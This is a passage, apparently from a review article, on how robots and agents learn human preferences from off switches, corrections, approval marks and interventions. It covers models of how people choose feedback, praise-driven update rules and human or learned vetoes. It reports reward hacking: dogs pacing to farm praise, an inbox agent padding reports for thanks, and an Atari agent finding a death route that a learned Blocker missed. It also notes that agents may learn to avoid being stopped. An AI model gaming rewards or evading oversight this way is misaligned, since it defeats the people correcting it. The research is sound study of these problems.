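Pressing "off" means something different when she can also give corrections. If she cared only about the rug, she would say "go round" 87% of the time and press "off" only 12% of the time. If she didn't want the errand done (C), she would press "off" 79% of the time. Pressing "off" is therefore now strong evidence for C.

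This changes what the robot should do next. If she said "go round", going round is worth 0.80 on average, so the robot should do it. If she chose "off" over "go round", going round is worth −0.71 and the robot should abandon the errand. If "off" was her only way to object, going round is worth 0.01, practically the same as stopping.

The robot also treats silence as evidence in this model. If she can only press "off" or stay silent, and she lets the robot cross, its belief in A rises from 1/3 to 0.80. This increase is reasonable if she was watching. If she was in another room, she would have been silent whatever the robot did, so it should learn nothing from her silence.

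### Choosing a kind of feedback

The example puts all three replies in one list. Jeon and colleagues instead model a person with several kinds of feedback available as choosing in two stages. She first makes what they call the meta-choice, picking a kind of feedback such as the off switch or corrections, and then picks a particular reply of that kind. The probability that she picks a kind is proportional to exp(β₀ × the average reward she can expect from using it).

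The parameter β₀ measures how well a person chooses which kind of feedback to give. Each kind also has its own β, which measures how well she gives that feedback, because someone may be right to correct a heavy robot arm and still push it to the wrong place.

In the rug example, suppose one kind of feedback consists of "off" and silence, and the other of "go round" and silence. If β₀ is 0, she picks the kind at random, so the robot learns nothing from which kind she picked, and its probabilities return to 0.01, 0.495 and 0.495. If β₀ is 2, "off" gives 0.01, 0.11 and 0.88, close to the result from the single list. β₀ therefore controls how much the robot infers from the corrections she didn't make.

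Jeon and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid where a robot has to reach a goal and avoid lava. A simulated person could switch the robot off or correct its path. In one layout, every available correction ran through lava, so switching off was the better choice. In the other, correcting was better. They compared a robot that used only the feedback the person gave with one that also used the kind of feedback the person didn't choose.

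The second robot learned more in both layouts. When the person chose to switch it off rather than correct it, it became more confident that lava was bad. If she chose to correct it instead, it learned that reaching the goal mattered to her. As a result, it made better choices in new grids. The two robots did equally well at β₀ = 0, and the second robot's advantage grew as β₀ rose.

That comparison gave the robot the true β₀. In a further test, the robot had to assume a value, which could be wrong. A wrong value did little damage if the simulated person picked the kind of feedback at least moderately well. If she picked at random and the robot assumed she had picked deliberately, its beliefs and choices went badly wrong. Jeon and colleagues conclude that it is safer not to assume a deliberate choice when a person is poor at choosing between kinds of feedback.

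Summer Yue still wanted her inbox sorted when she killed her agent's processes, so a system that assumed she had chosen deliberately would have wrongly concluded that she didn't. A low β₀ is probably sensible for an emergency stop, and a higher one for a calm exchange. The simulations don't test this, because they use the same β₀ however urgent the situation is.

### "Do not go into the water"

An instruction often permits behaviour that the speaker plainly doesn't want. Jeon and colleagues give the example "Do not go into the water". A robot that stands still obeys this, but if the person had wanted it to stand still, she would have told it to.

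Linguists call this kind of inference pragmatic. The listener interprets a sentence partly by considering what else the speaker could have said. Reward-rational choice produces such inferences without a special rule for language, because its formula compares every reply with the alternatives. When applied to language, reward-rational choice is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard account of pragmatic reasoning.

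Suppose the person in the rug example says "keep off the rug", and her other options were "off" and silence. Two trajectories fit the instruction, going round and stopping. Read literally, the instruction favours neither, so grounding gives each a probability of one half. The instruction is therefore worth 0.5 in A, 0.5 in B and −0.5 in C. With β = 2, the robot's belief becomes 0.05 for A, 0.71 for B and 0.25 for C. Going round is then worth 0.51 on average and stopping is worth 0, so the robot goes round.

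Much of this comes from her choosing not to use the off switch. Without the "off" option, going round would be worth only 0.16, because someone who wanted the errand abandoned might have had to settle for "keep off the rug". An objection can therefore be more informative when the person could have chosen "off" instead.

The inference fails if the person isn't choosing her words. In an emergency like Yue's, OpenClaw's cruder rule of stopping at "do not do that" is safer.

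### Asking for one kind of reply

A robot can also choose which kind of feedback to request. Jeon and colleagues propose the kind with the highest expected information gain, which is the average amount the reply will reduce the robot's uncertainty about the reward. At the start of the rug example, asking the person to choose between "off" and "carry on" has an expected gain of 0.58 bits. Adding "go round" as an option raises this to 0.84 bits.

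They tried this with demonstrations, in which the person shows the robot a whole route, and comparisons, in which she picks the better of two routes. In simulated grids, demonstrations worked better at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons worked better later, for settling the details. A robot that could ask for either did better than one restricted to demonstrations and needed fewer rounds than one restricted to comparisons.

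Emergency stops do little to narrow down the possible reward functions. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared how many reward functions remained possible after demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops, using a small simulated world and a perfectly reliable teacher. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the fewest and stops left the most. With unlimited feedback, the order from fewest to most was comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and stops. A stop rules out little because it compares one planned route with standing still at one point along it.

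A stop gives the robot more information about what the person wants if its timing counts as part of the choice. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the person sees the whole planned path and picks the best point to end it. The choice set then contains every possible stopping time instead of just "off" and "carry on". The robot learns from a late stop that the earlier part of the path was acceptable.

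*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) also uses timing, but in its model a stop becomes more likely as the robot's mistakes accumulate. The paper scores the behaviour that results from each kind of feedback, with 0 for random behaviour and 100 for a robot trained on the true reward. In a grid with a cliff, 256 stops alone scored 84, one demonstration 80, 64 comparisons 59 and 64 ratings 41.

This result shows that many well-timed stops can teach a robot a good deal, but the numbers of replies were too unequal to show that one stop teaches more than one comparison. Baur and colleagues found that stops identified unsafe areas clearly but gave little guidance about where to go. Stops were often more useful when combined with other feedback. In a grid where only the goal gave a reward, adding stops to ratings raised the score from 59 to 71.

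The value of a reply depends on how much effort it takes as well as how much information it gives. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this trade-off for people working alongside robots. Binary ratings are quick and easy to give, but the robot needs more of them. In the rug example, if the question with three answers takes the person twice as much effort as "off or carry on", it yields 0.42 bits per unit of effort, and "off or carry on" is the better question.

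*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a robot that makes this choice repeatedly. The robot is given its task but not the side effects that the person minds, such as broken vases. It can ask her to approve single actions, correct its actions, rank two actions or demonstrate an action. It can also ask how severe a mistake was, and in one domain it can use the direction of her gaze.

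The robot first decides where to ask. It groups similar situations and asks more often about the groups in which her last replies contradicted what it had believed. It then picks the format with the highest score:

p / (V × C) + √(log t / (n + ε))

Here p is the probability that she will reply in that format, C is the effort it takes her, n is the number of times she has used it, t is the current round, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. V is how far the robot's model still differs from her replies after training on them. The first term favours formats that she finds easy, that she is likely to answer in and that the model has learned well from. The second favours formats that the robot has rarely tried. Anand and Saisubramanian say the method maximises information gain, and they use that name for V. But V measures what the model has failed to learn, so the formula favours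 formats with a small V.

In four simulated domains, this robot caused no more damage than the rival methods, including one that chose formats using Ghosal and colleagues' approach. Corrections alone also worked well with few requests, but they require someone to watch the robot constantly. Approvals needed many more requests. Being careful also raised the cost of the task itself. In a navigation task where the robot could not avoid all damage, the average cost of reaching the goal was 49, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored side effects and 51 for one that knew all the penalties in advance.

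All the people in this experiment were simulated or recorded. The method assumes that any reply is immediate and correct. It also requires knowing in advance how likely the person is to use each format and how much effort each one takes her, which would be among the hardest things to find out in practice.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes requesting the feedback with the largest guaranteed reduction in error, whatever the reply. This suits a robot that must not waste a question, though the robot may pass over a question that would usually have taught it more.

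*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) tested comparisons with real users. Telling people which feature the robot was unsure about significantly improved the reward it learned from them. One participant found the robot easier to teach when she knew what it was unsure about. Another wasn't sure how much weight to give that feature relative to the others. An explanation can therefore change how a person chooses, and the standard formula does not account for that.

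### When the model of the person is wrong

All of this depends on the robot's model of the person, which can be wrong about what she could have done and how reliably she chooses. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) illustrates the first mistake with a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she hasn't noticed the cheaper, larger one beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

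The rug example can go wrong in the same way. Suppose B is true and the person doesn't know the robot understands "go round". She presses "off" because it seems to be her only option. The robot assumes she was choosing among all three replies and becomes 86% sure that she doesn't want the errand done, so it gives up an errand she wanted. Telling her which replies the robot understands would prevent this mistake.

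Freedman and colleagues simulated many such mismatches with demonstrations in grids containing lava. In every class of mismatch, the median loss was zero, because the wrong belief usually led to the same behaviour. The worst losses occurred when the person's real options only partly overlapped with those the robot imagined and did not include the best one. In the extreme case, the robot interpreted her reply as the one that was worst under her true reward, and so inferred the opposite of what she wanted.

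Another simulation tested a mistake that real people might make. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people tend to when they hear the word "goal". The robot assumed that she had also considered a route that avoided the lava but did not end at the goal. When she demonstrated a long route that crossed some lava, the robot inferred that she had rejected the safer one, and it learned a badly wrong reward.

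A related difficulty is the size of the choice set. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) objects that many versions of the method, including the one for demonstrations, need a very large or even infinite set of choices. The sum at the bottom of the formula runs over all of them, which for language would mean every instruction the person could sensibly have given. Jeon and colleagues accept that the exact calculation is often intractable. Working systems approximate it, which adds another assumption about what the person could have said.

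The second mistake is to set β to 1, or to some other fixed value, for every kind of feedback, as many systems do. Ghosal and colleagues argue that β should differ between kinds, because picking the better of two routes is usually much easier than demonstrating one. They also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it.

In the rug example, suppose that the rug is harmless and the person is careless, with a true β of 0.5. She will still say "go round" 31% of the time. If she does, a robot that assumes β = 10 will put the chance that the rug is harmless at about 1 in 22,000. If she later lets the robot cross once, it will become more than 99.9% sure that the rug is harmless. A robot that assumes β = 0.5 would have put that chance at 28% after her first reply.

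Assuming too low a β mostly slows learning. If the person's true β is 2 and the robot assumes 0.5, it has to hear "go round" seven times before it is 95% sure that the rug matters, instead of twice with the right value. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that if the person chooses perfectly, the true reward remains among the best explanations of her replies whatever β the robot assumes. They also prove that if she makes a mistake, the probability the robot's model gives that reply under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

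The researchers' remedy is to measure β for each kind of feedback. In a calibration session, they give the person a known reward function and ask her to respond as if she wanted it. The formula contains only the product of β and the reward, so without a known reward, a careful person with mild preferences looks the same as a careless one with strong preferences. In simulations with noisy feedback, twenty calibration replies were enough for the robot to learn almost as well as if it had known the true β.

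The fitted value also reduced the losses from some errors that aren't random, including when the simulated person was short-sighted or paid attention only to the most intense part of an experience. It did not help when she was too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen, since a single number for unreliability can't represent every systematic bias.

β also affects which kind of feedback the robot should request. Demonstrations were the most informative when the simulated person was highly reliable, but comparisons were better when she was not, even if β was the same for both. A careless person giving a demonstration has many uninformative routes to choose from, whereas the robot can pick two routes for a comparison so that either answer is useful. The common practice of starting with demonstrations is therefore a poor rule for people who are bad at demonstrating.

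Ghosal and colleagues checked this with seven people, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and also answered easy comparisons. Fitting β improved learning from the demonstrations and did not harm learning from the comparisons. It helped especially when the robot could choose between the two kinds of feedback. A grid task with seven people is too small a test to show much about the size of the effect, but the direction agrees with the simulations.

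Combining kinds of feedback offers some protection if β is wrong anyway. Baur and colleagues gave their combined system false assumptions about one kind of feedback at a time. In the two grids they report most fully, the system kept at least 90% of its performance when the false assumptions were about comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38% to 50% when they were about demonstrations. The feedback was again simulated, and the errors were in the noise level, not in subtler things like a person misunderstanding her options.

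Calibration also has a practical limit, as Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge. It may be hard to make someone sincerely pursue a goal that isn't hers, and their experiments leave out the time and mental effort that replies take. A person's reliability also probably depends on how much time she has, so a β fitted in a calm calibration session may be much too high for someone hurrying to stop a machine.

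## Learning from marks of approval and disapproval

People can often tell that an act was bad before they can say what would have been better. A trainer watching a robot can press a plus or minus key, and a chatbot user can click thumbs up or thumbs down. These marks rate the act without specifying a better one. Under reward-rational choice, a −1 implies a comparison with what the person had expected, which the robot has to infer. The best-known systems that learned from live marks, which date from roughly 2005 to 2017, used simpler rules. Their designers disagreed about what a mark represents, so the same "no" can change a robot's behaviour differently depending on the system.

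### Four update rules for one "no"

Suppose a robot carries cups back and forth across a room with a rug in the middle. It can go straight across the rug or take a long or short way round it. It first goes straight across, and its owner says "no" (−1). Next it takes the long way, which is an improvement, and she says "good" (+1). It takes the short way, and she says "good" again. When it then goes back to the long way, she says "no", because she now knows it can do better.

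The most obvious approach is to treat marks as reward, which the robot tries to maximise over time. Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) built a video game to study how people give reward and punishment to a reinforcement-learning agent. A standard update rule for such an agent is

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[f + γ max Q − Q(a)]

where f is the mark and Q(a) estimates the total of all marks that will follow if the robot does a. The learning rate α sets how far one mark moves the estimate, γ sets how much a mark counts if it comes one step later, and max Q is the best estimate at the next decision. Let α be 0.5 and γ 0.9, with every estimate starting at 0. The first "no" lowers crossing to −0.5. The second "no" lowers the long way from 0.5 only to 0.08, because the robot will soon be back at the rug, where it can expect praise for the short way.

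Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, leave the future out. They argue that an attentive trainer has already considered the long-term effects of an act when she marks it, so the mark is a direct label of the act's worth. Their system, TAMER, learns to predict the mark and picks the act with the highest prediction. With a separate estimate Ĥ(a) for each act, the rule is

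Ĥ(a) ← Ĥ(a) + α[f − Ĥ(a)]

The second "no" now takes the long way from 0.5 to −0.25.

COACH, which MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, treats a mark as a judgement relative to what the robot usually does. The technical term is the advantage, A(a) = Q(a) − V. Here Q(a) is the worth of doing a and then carrying on as usual, measured by what the person wants, and V is the average worth of the robot's current policy. Say that crossing is worth 0, the long way 5 and the short way 8. For a robot that nearly always crosses, the long way has an advantage of about +5. For one that nearly always takes the short way, it has an advantage of about −3. The owner's two marks on the long way are therefore consistent. COACH stores no estimate of reward and changes the policy directly:

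θ ← θ + α f ∇log π(a)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, π(a) is the probability of the act, and ∇log π(a) is the direction of change in θ that makes the act more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction, and a "no" moves it the opposite way. If the robot starts with equal probabilities and α is 1, the second "no" reduces the probability of the long way from 36% to 15%.

Finally, a mark can be a noisy label. In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues assume that "right" or "wrong" matches the truth with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an act minus the number of "wrong" ones, the act is right with probability

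C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, one "no" puts the chance that an act is right at 20%, while a "good" and a "no" cancel out, leaving it at 50%. If only one act can be right, each act's probability is proportional to (C / (1 − C))^Δ, which here is 4^Δ. The algorithm, called Advise, multiplies these probabilities by those the robot has learned from ordinary, programmed reward, so whichever source is more certain has more influence.

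After the four marks, the robots stand as follows:

| | Cross | Long way | Short way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward over time (expected total) | −0.50 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| TAMER (predicted mark) | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| COACH (probability of doing it) | 10% | 15% | 75% |
| Advise (probability that it is right) | 5% | 19% | 76% |

All four methods favour the short way. They respond differently when the owner, who has started to take good behaviour for granted, gives it only +0.2. The expected total rises to 0.79 and COACH's probability to 76%. Advise ignores the strength of praise, so it counts another "right" and rises to 93%. TAMER's prediction falls from 0.50 to 0.35, so the mild praise has the same effect as criticism.

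MacGlashan and colleagues showed that this can undo a lesson. They taught a small wheeled robot running TAMER to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid presses of the reward button, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer rewarded it with a single press, it drove off. Suppose the rapid presses had raised the estimate for staying to 5, while the estimate for driving forward was 4. A single press worth 1 would pull the estimate for staying down to 3, below the estimate for driving forward. Knox and Stone had suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, and they chose a learner that keeps adjusting to new marks, but here that adjustment made the robot abandon the correct action.

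### Do people grade on a curve?

MacGlashan and colleagues also tested whether people's marks depend on how the learner has been behaving. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without stepping on green ones. The researchers had secretly scripted the dog's behavior. For the first two rounds, each dog either walked through the green tiles, took a safe detour or took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. On a slider from −50 to 50, participants gave the first step of that detour an average of +9.8 if their dog had been walking through the green tiles, −18.3 if it had already been taking the detour, and −10.8 if it had been taking the best route.

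So the same step can earn praise or punishment depending on what came before, which neither TAMER nor Advise allows for. The result doesn't fit the advantage exactly either. A dog that repeats its usual detour does no better or worse than its own policy, so under the advantage its mark should be about zero, but people punished it. They were probably comparing the dog partly with its past and partly with the behaviour they wanted.

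A further difficulty is that people also use reward to guide what the learner does next, as Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) found in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*. A teacher might press the plus key as the robot turns towards a bowl, meaning "yes, pick that up", but each of the four rules would credit the press to the turn. When the researchers added guidance to the simulated robot, a second user study showed significant improvements on several measures. Their earlier article lists two other changes prompted by watching people teach, which were to make the learner's state more visible and to make the learner respond to errors. Griffith and colleagues describe one such response, in which a negative mark changed the agent's estimate and also made the agent go back to its previous state.

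### A dog that never reaches the house

An agent that adds up praise may earn more by never finishing its task. Consider a dog one step from the house it should enter. Going in earns 1 and ends the task. Stepping back earns nothing, but stepping forward again earns 0.5 because the owner likes to encourage it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, going in is worth 1, while stepping back and forth forever is worth 0.45 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.37, so the dog keeps pacing outside.

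Each of the owner's marks makes sense as a comment on a single step. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, used such loops to find out what people think they are doing when they praise. If people think of praise as an incentive, they should avoid creating loops, but they have no reason to if they think of it as a message ("that step was right").

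In the first experiment, 39 people marked 24 single moves in a small garden, each made by a different dog, on a slider running from a mild electric shock through scolding and praise to a few treats. Afterwards they judged whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of punishment and reward to nothing at all. The researchers used these judgements to count only the loops that a participant's own answers implied a dog would find worthwhile, and 36 of the 39 people had produced at least one. Because people might see treats as an incentive and praise as a message, the researchers repeated the experiment with a purely physical scale and a purely verbal one. They found no detectable difference, as 36 of 40 people produced loops with the physical scale and 35 of 40 with the verbal one.

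Other participants, about as many as graded steps as right or wrong, rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. They were marking where the dog was allowed to be, and their marks also produced loops.

People might still correct a loop once they see a dog exploit it. To test this, Ho and colleagues had 180 people train live learning programs for ten simulated days. Four programs maximised praise in various ways, and the other two used Bayesian inference to work out which behaviour the teacher was trying to signal. People taught all six to stay on the path, but only the two that treated marks as signals reliably learned to enter the house. People showed no sign of cutting their praise for intermediate steps when the dog was exploiting it. They gave slightly more of it to the programs that could plan ahead, which are better at finding the loop and were the hardest to teach.

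This seems to conflict with *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, in which Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal report that people adjust their teaching as they form a model of the learner. But the two findings can both be true. In another of Ho's experiments, people's ratings of a dog's ability closely followed its true ability, with an average correlation of 0.95. They noticed how well the dog was doing, but apparently not that it was after the treats. People also seem to read marks as messages when they are the ones receiving them. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one, as long as it communicates something.

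### Ways out of the loop

The teacher can remove the loop. In the example above, the loop stops being worthwhile if she punishes each step back by more than 0.26 or raises the reward for entering the house above 2.37. Ho and colleagues simulated a teacher who gave praise only at the goal and punished wrong moves, and she eventually taught all six programs. But this approach requires the teacher to do the learner's calculations in advance and withhold encouragement from a dog that is doing the right thing. The 180 participants mostly failed to do this, even with a bonus at stake.

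TAMER removes the loop by ignoring future praise. The trainer must then do all the looking ahead, and the agent can become only as good as her marks allow. Knox and Stone had nine people train agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game, when other methods had barely begun to learn. But the best of those methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, because they didn't think they could make the agent any better. Later work let the agent plan ahead using the marks it had learned to predict. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, this requires a model of the environment and special treatment of how a task ends. The second requirement makes sense, because entering the house stops the praise.

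If marks really are advantages, the robot gains nothing by circling. An advantage compares an action with the robot's own average, so the marks it can expect later add up to zero whatever it does now. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses this fact to prove that a variant of COACH converges under advantage feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues claim convergence only to a local optimum, a policy that small changes can't improve but that may not be the best one.

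The proof requires praise to fade to nothing once the robot has learned the task, but real praise doesn't fade completely. Ho and colleagues showed people a dog that performed perfectly for seven days in a row. Praise for the intermediate steps declined steadily but was still about 0.43 on a scale with a maximum of 1. In plain COACH, this lingering praise does little harm because it strengthens only the step it follows. In versions where a mark also affects earlier steps, it would strengthen the step away from the house that made the next praise possible.

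Advise avoids the loop because it never turns a label into reward that the learner can collect. Griffith and colleagues compared it with reward shaping, which adds marks to the programmed reward, in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. They scored each method by its gain over a learner without feedback, as a share of the maximum possible reward. When the teacher labelled every act correctly, Advise gained 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while reward shaping gained 0.54 and 0.11. When she labelled half of the acts and was right 80% of the time, Advise still did better than reward shaping in Frogger (0.22 against 0.05) but worse in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.17).

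The teacher in these tests was a program that made random errors, and Advise was given the true value of C. People's inconsistencies are often not random. The owner in the rug example praised the long way and later rejected it for good reasons, but Advise would treat the change as a random error.

### When the teacher says nothing

Suppose the owner gives no mark after a fifth trip by the short way. An agent that maximises reward treats this as a mark of 0, so its estimate for the short way drops from 0.73 to 0.69. TAMER skips the update because, as Knox and Stone note, the trainer may not be paying attention, or may be satisfied with the result and have stopped training. COACH multiplies its update by the mark, so a mark of 0 changes nothing, and Advise has no label to count.

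Ignoring silence is safe but loses information if the trainer is silent on purpose. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, treat marks as communication whose meaning depends on the trainer's habits. Their user studies show that people use a variety of strategies. For some trainers, silence means that the act was correct, and for others it means that the act was incorrect.

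A robot can also use Bayes' rule to interpret a teacher's silence. Suppose a teacher praises 90% of right acts but scolds only 10% of wrong ones. She is silent after 10% of right acts and 90% of wrong ones, so if the robot initially thought the act was equally likely to be right or wrong, her silence makes it 90% sure that the act was wrong. If she instead scolds 90% of wrong acts and praises 10% of right ones, the same silence makes it 90% sure that the act was right. A robot that mistakes one type of teacher for the other will therefore draw the opposite conclusion from the one her silence supports.

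It therefore has to learn her habits along with the task. MacGlashan and colleagues note that Loftin's approach includes adjustable parameters for how often the trainer gives explicit praise or punishment, and the Loftin study found that interpreting silence accurately can speed up learning significantly. The obvious danger is that a teacher's habits may change. If she praised every good step for the first ten minutes and then left the room, she would appear to disapprove of everything the robot did afterward.

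### How much a rating adds

A graded mark can carry more information than a plus or a minus, but usually less than the scale allows. On Ho's continuous slider, 79% of answers fell within 0.05 of one of the five labelled points, and the researchers replaced the slider with five buttons for the live-training experiments. Five levels carry at most 2.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for a yes or no.

How the robot should use the extra information depends on the update rule. In COACH, a +4 moves the policy four times as far as a +1 with the same reach into the past, so a trainer can stress what matters most. In TAMER, the robot learns to predict the strength of the mark, which is how a single press came to undo a lesson. If every plus counted as exactly 1 and presses didn't add up, another plus could never pull the estimate down. If marks are read as rewards, the robot has to add them together, but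 people don't treat them as numbers that add up. Ho and colleagues told participants that the scale was balanced, so two scoldings and two praises should cancel out. Yet 25 of the 39 participants thought a dog would prefer that sequence to nothing, and 7 thought it wouldn't care.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to neural networks, allows only marks of −1, 0 and 1, so a mark sets the direction of the change but not its size. This is probably a sensible default for a robot with several users, since "fine" can be mild approval from one person and the highest praise from another. Ratings also did no better than comparisons in Baur and colleagues' cliff grid.

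### Marks that arrive late

A trainer needs time to see an act, judge it and press a key. MacGlashan and colleagues put the typical delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. In Tetris, where the agent makes less than one move per second, the delay hardly matters. The team's wheeled robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so by the time a mark arrived, the robot had made 6 to 24 more decisions.

TAMER spreads each mark over recent acts in proportion to the probability that the trainer was reacting to them. Knox and Stone tried this in Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill and acts about every 150 milliseconds. They assumed that any delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a mark arrives just as an act ends, that act gets no credit, because nobody reacts that fast. The act before it gets 25% of the credit, and the two before that get 37.5%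 each. Nineteen people trained agents this way, and on average the agents did better than a conventional learner tuned for quick results. Over the first five attempts, they also did better than one tuned for longer training, and after that the two were about equal.

COACH instead shifts every mark back by a fixed number of steps and then uses an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions that fades with time. Each mark changes the probability of every action still in the record. The wheeled robot had two traces. The trace for +1 and −1 lost half its strength in about 0.45 seconds. The trace for +4 took nearly four minutes to lose half, longer than any training session, so one strong reward credited almost everything the robot had done so far.

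This long reach let the trainer teach in a new way. The trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and gave a +4 when it arrived. The robot then went to the cylinder without the ball. COACH learned this and four other behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned three of the five and tended to forget earlier lessons. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the algorithm worked, so this shows what the method can do with an expert trainer. The method also makes stronger rewards reach further back in time, so someone who presses +4 because she is especially pleased with the last turn will also reward the wandering that preceded it.

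How far to shift the feedback also depends on the task and the trainer. The neural-network version of COACH used a delay of just over a second, about five times that of the original version.

### The same marks on current agents

The systems TAMER, COACH and Advise are now mostly of historical interest, but the marks they learned from are still in use. OpenClaw-RL, the 2026 training method for agents like Summer Yue's, uses the same three values as the neural-network COACH but takes them from the user's next message. This largely solves the timing problem, because a written reply follows a particular message. But "thanks, better" could mean that the answer was good or only that it was better than the last one, and a score of +1 doesn't record which.

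Loops also remain possible in principle wherever training adds up scores over a long task. Suppose an inbox agent earns +1 each time its user thanks it for a progress report, and another +1 for finishing. To maximise the total, the agent should send as many reports as the user will tolerate before finishing. Scoring only the finished job would remove that incentive, but the agent would then have to work out from a single mark which of several hundred steps was a mistake.

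## Learning when a person blocks, pushes or takes over

An intervention is a human act that changes what a system is doing while it is doing it, such as blocking a move, pushing a robot's arm or taking the controls. Disapproval comes after the act, when the damage may already be done, but an intervention can prevent the damage. It also leaves a record that the system can learn from. These two uses sometimes conflict, because a system that learns from being stopped may learn to avoid being stopped instead of learning to avoid the mistake.

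### Vetoes that a classifier learns to give

An agent that learns by trial and error usually has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent the worst mistakes by having a person look at the situation and the agent's proposed action at each step, before the action was carried out. If the action was catastrophic, meaning unacceptable even at the start of training, she replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. Her decisions to block or allow actions trained a second network, the Blocker, which then permanently took over the blocking.

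The researchers tried this on three Atari games and chose a catastrophe for each. In Pong, it was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was the agent shooting its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level. Two of the researchers acted as overseers. In each game, the overseer watched every frame for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down. The Blocker then supervised at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

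Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not trained with, including one the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

The method worked less well in Road Runner. Agents in this game tend to learn to die at the right moment so that they can repeat the easy first level and score more points. An early Blocker prevented the usual ways of dying. But after 16 million frames, the agent began running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner, where it waited for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably missed this position because it looked different from the others. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. Deaths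 fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, a rate 50 times lower than without oversight. A learned veto has to withstand an agent that keeps training and will tend to find any gap that raises its score.

Penalizing catastrophes without blocking them worked less well. The researchers trained a comparison agent that a person blocked at first but that later only lost points for catastrophes, and it never stopped causing them. In Pong, the reason seems to be forgetting. An agent that has learned to avoid a mistake stops seeing examples of it, and further training can overwrite what it learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability its network gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. When the researchers switched off learning and had the agent always take its top-rated action, it attempted no catastrophes. With learning on, the same kind of agent attempted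 about 0.08 per game. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place, because the agent never becomes reliably safe without it.

The amount of human work depends on how often the agent misbehaves:

hours of oversight = time per frame × frames per attempted catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds per frame × 166 frames per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples, or about 4.4 hours. Attempts were that frequent because a new agent blunders often. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames, and collecting the same 120 examples at that rate would take about 110 days. A veto is therefore much harder to learn from an agent that already behaves well, which is the kind people are most likely to use. Saunders and colleagues also estimate that overseeing an agent in Montezuma's Revenge until it had reached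 every room with a dangerous ledge would take at least a year.

The researchers chose catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment. A veto is of little use if the decisive error came hundreds of frames earlier, as it often does when a player loses a point in Pong. To reduce the overseer's work, they suggest, among other things, having the overseer explain what made an action catastrophic. Each label would take longer, but the Blocker might need fewer of them.

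### From a stop to a forecast

Companies that test self-driving vehicles already record every disengagement, meaning each time a safety driver switches off the vehicle's autonomy. They mostly use these records to measure progress and find faults. *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) used disengagements as training data.

A small wheeled robot drove along pavements while a person followed with a remote control. She disengaged it when it hit an obstacle, drove into the street or turned into a driveway, or when it was about to do so. She then steered it back onto the pavement and switched its autonomy on again. These interventions were the only description of the task the robot received. The method assumes that she steps in because the robot has failed or is about to fail, so a robot that avoids disengagements is doing what she wants.

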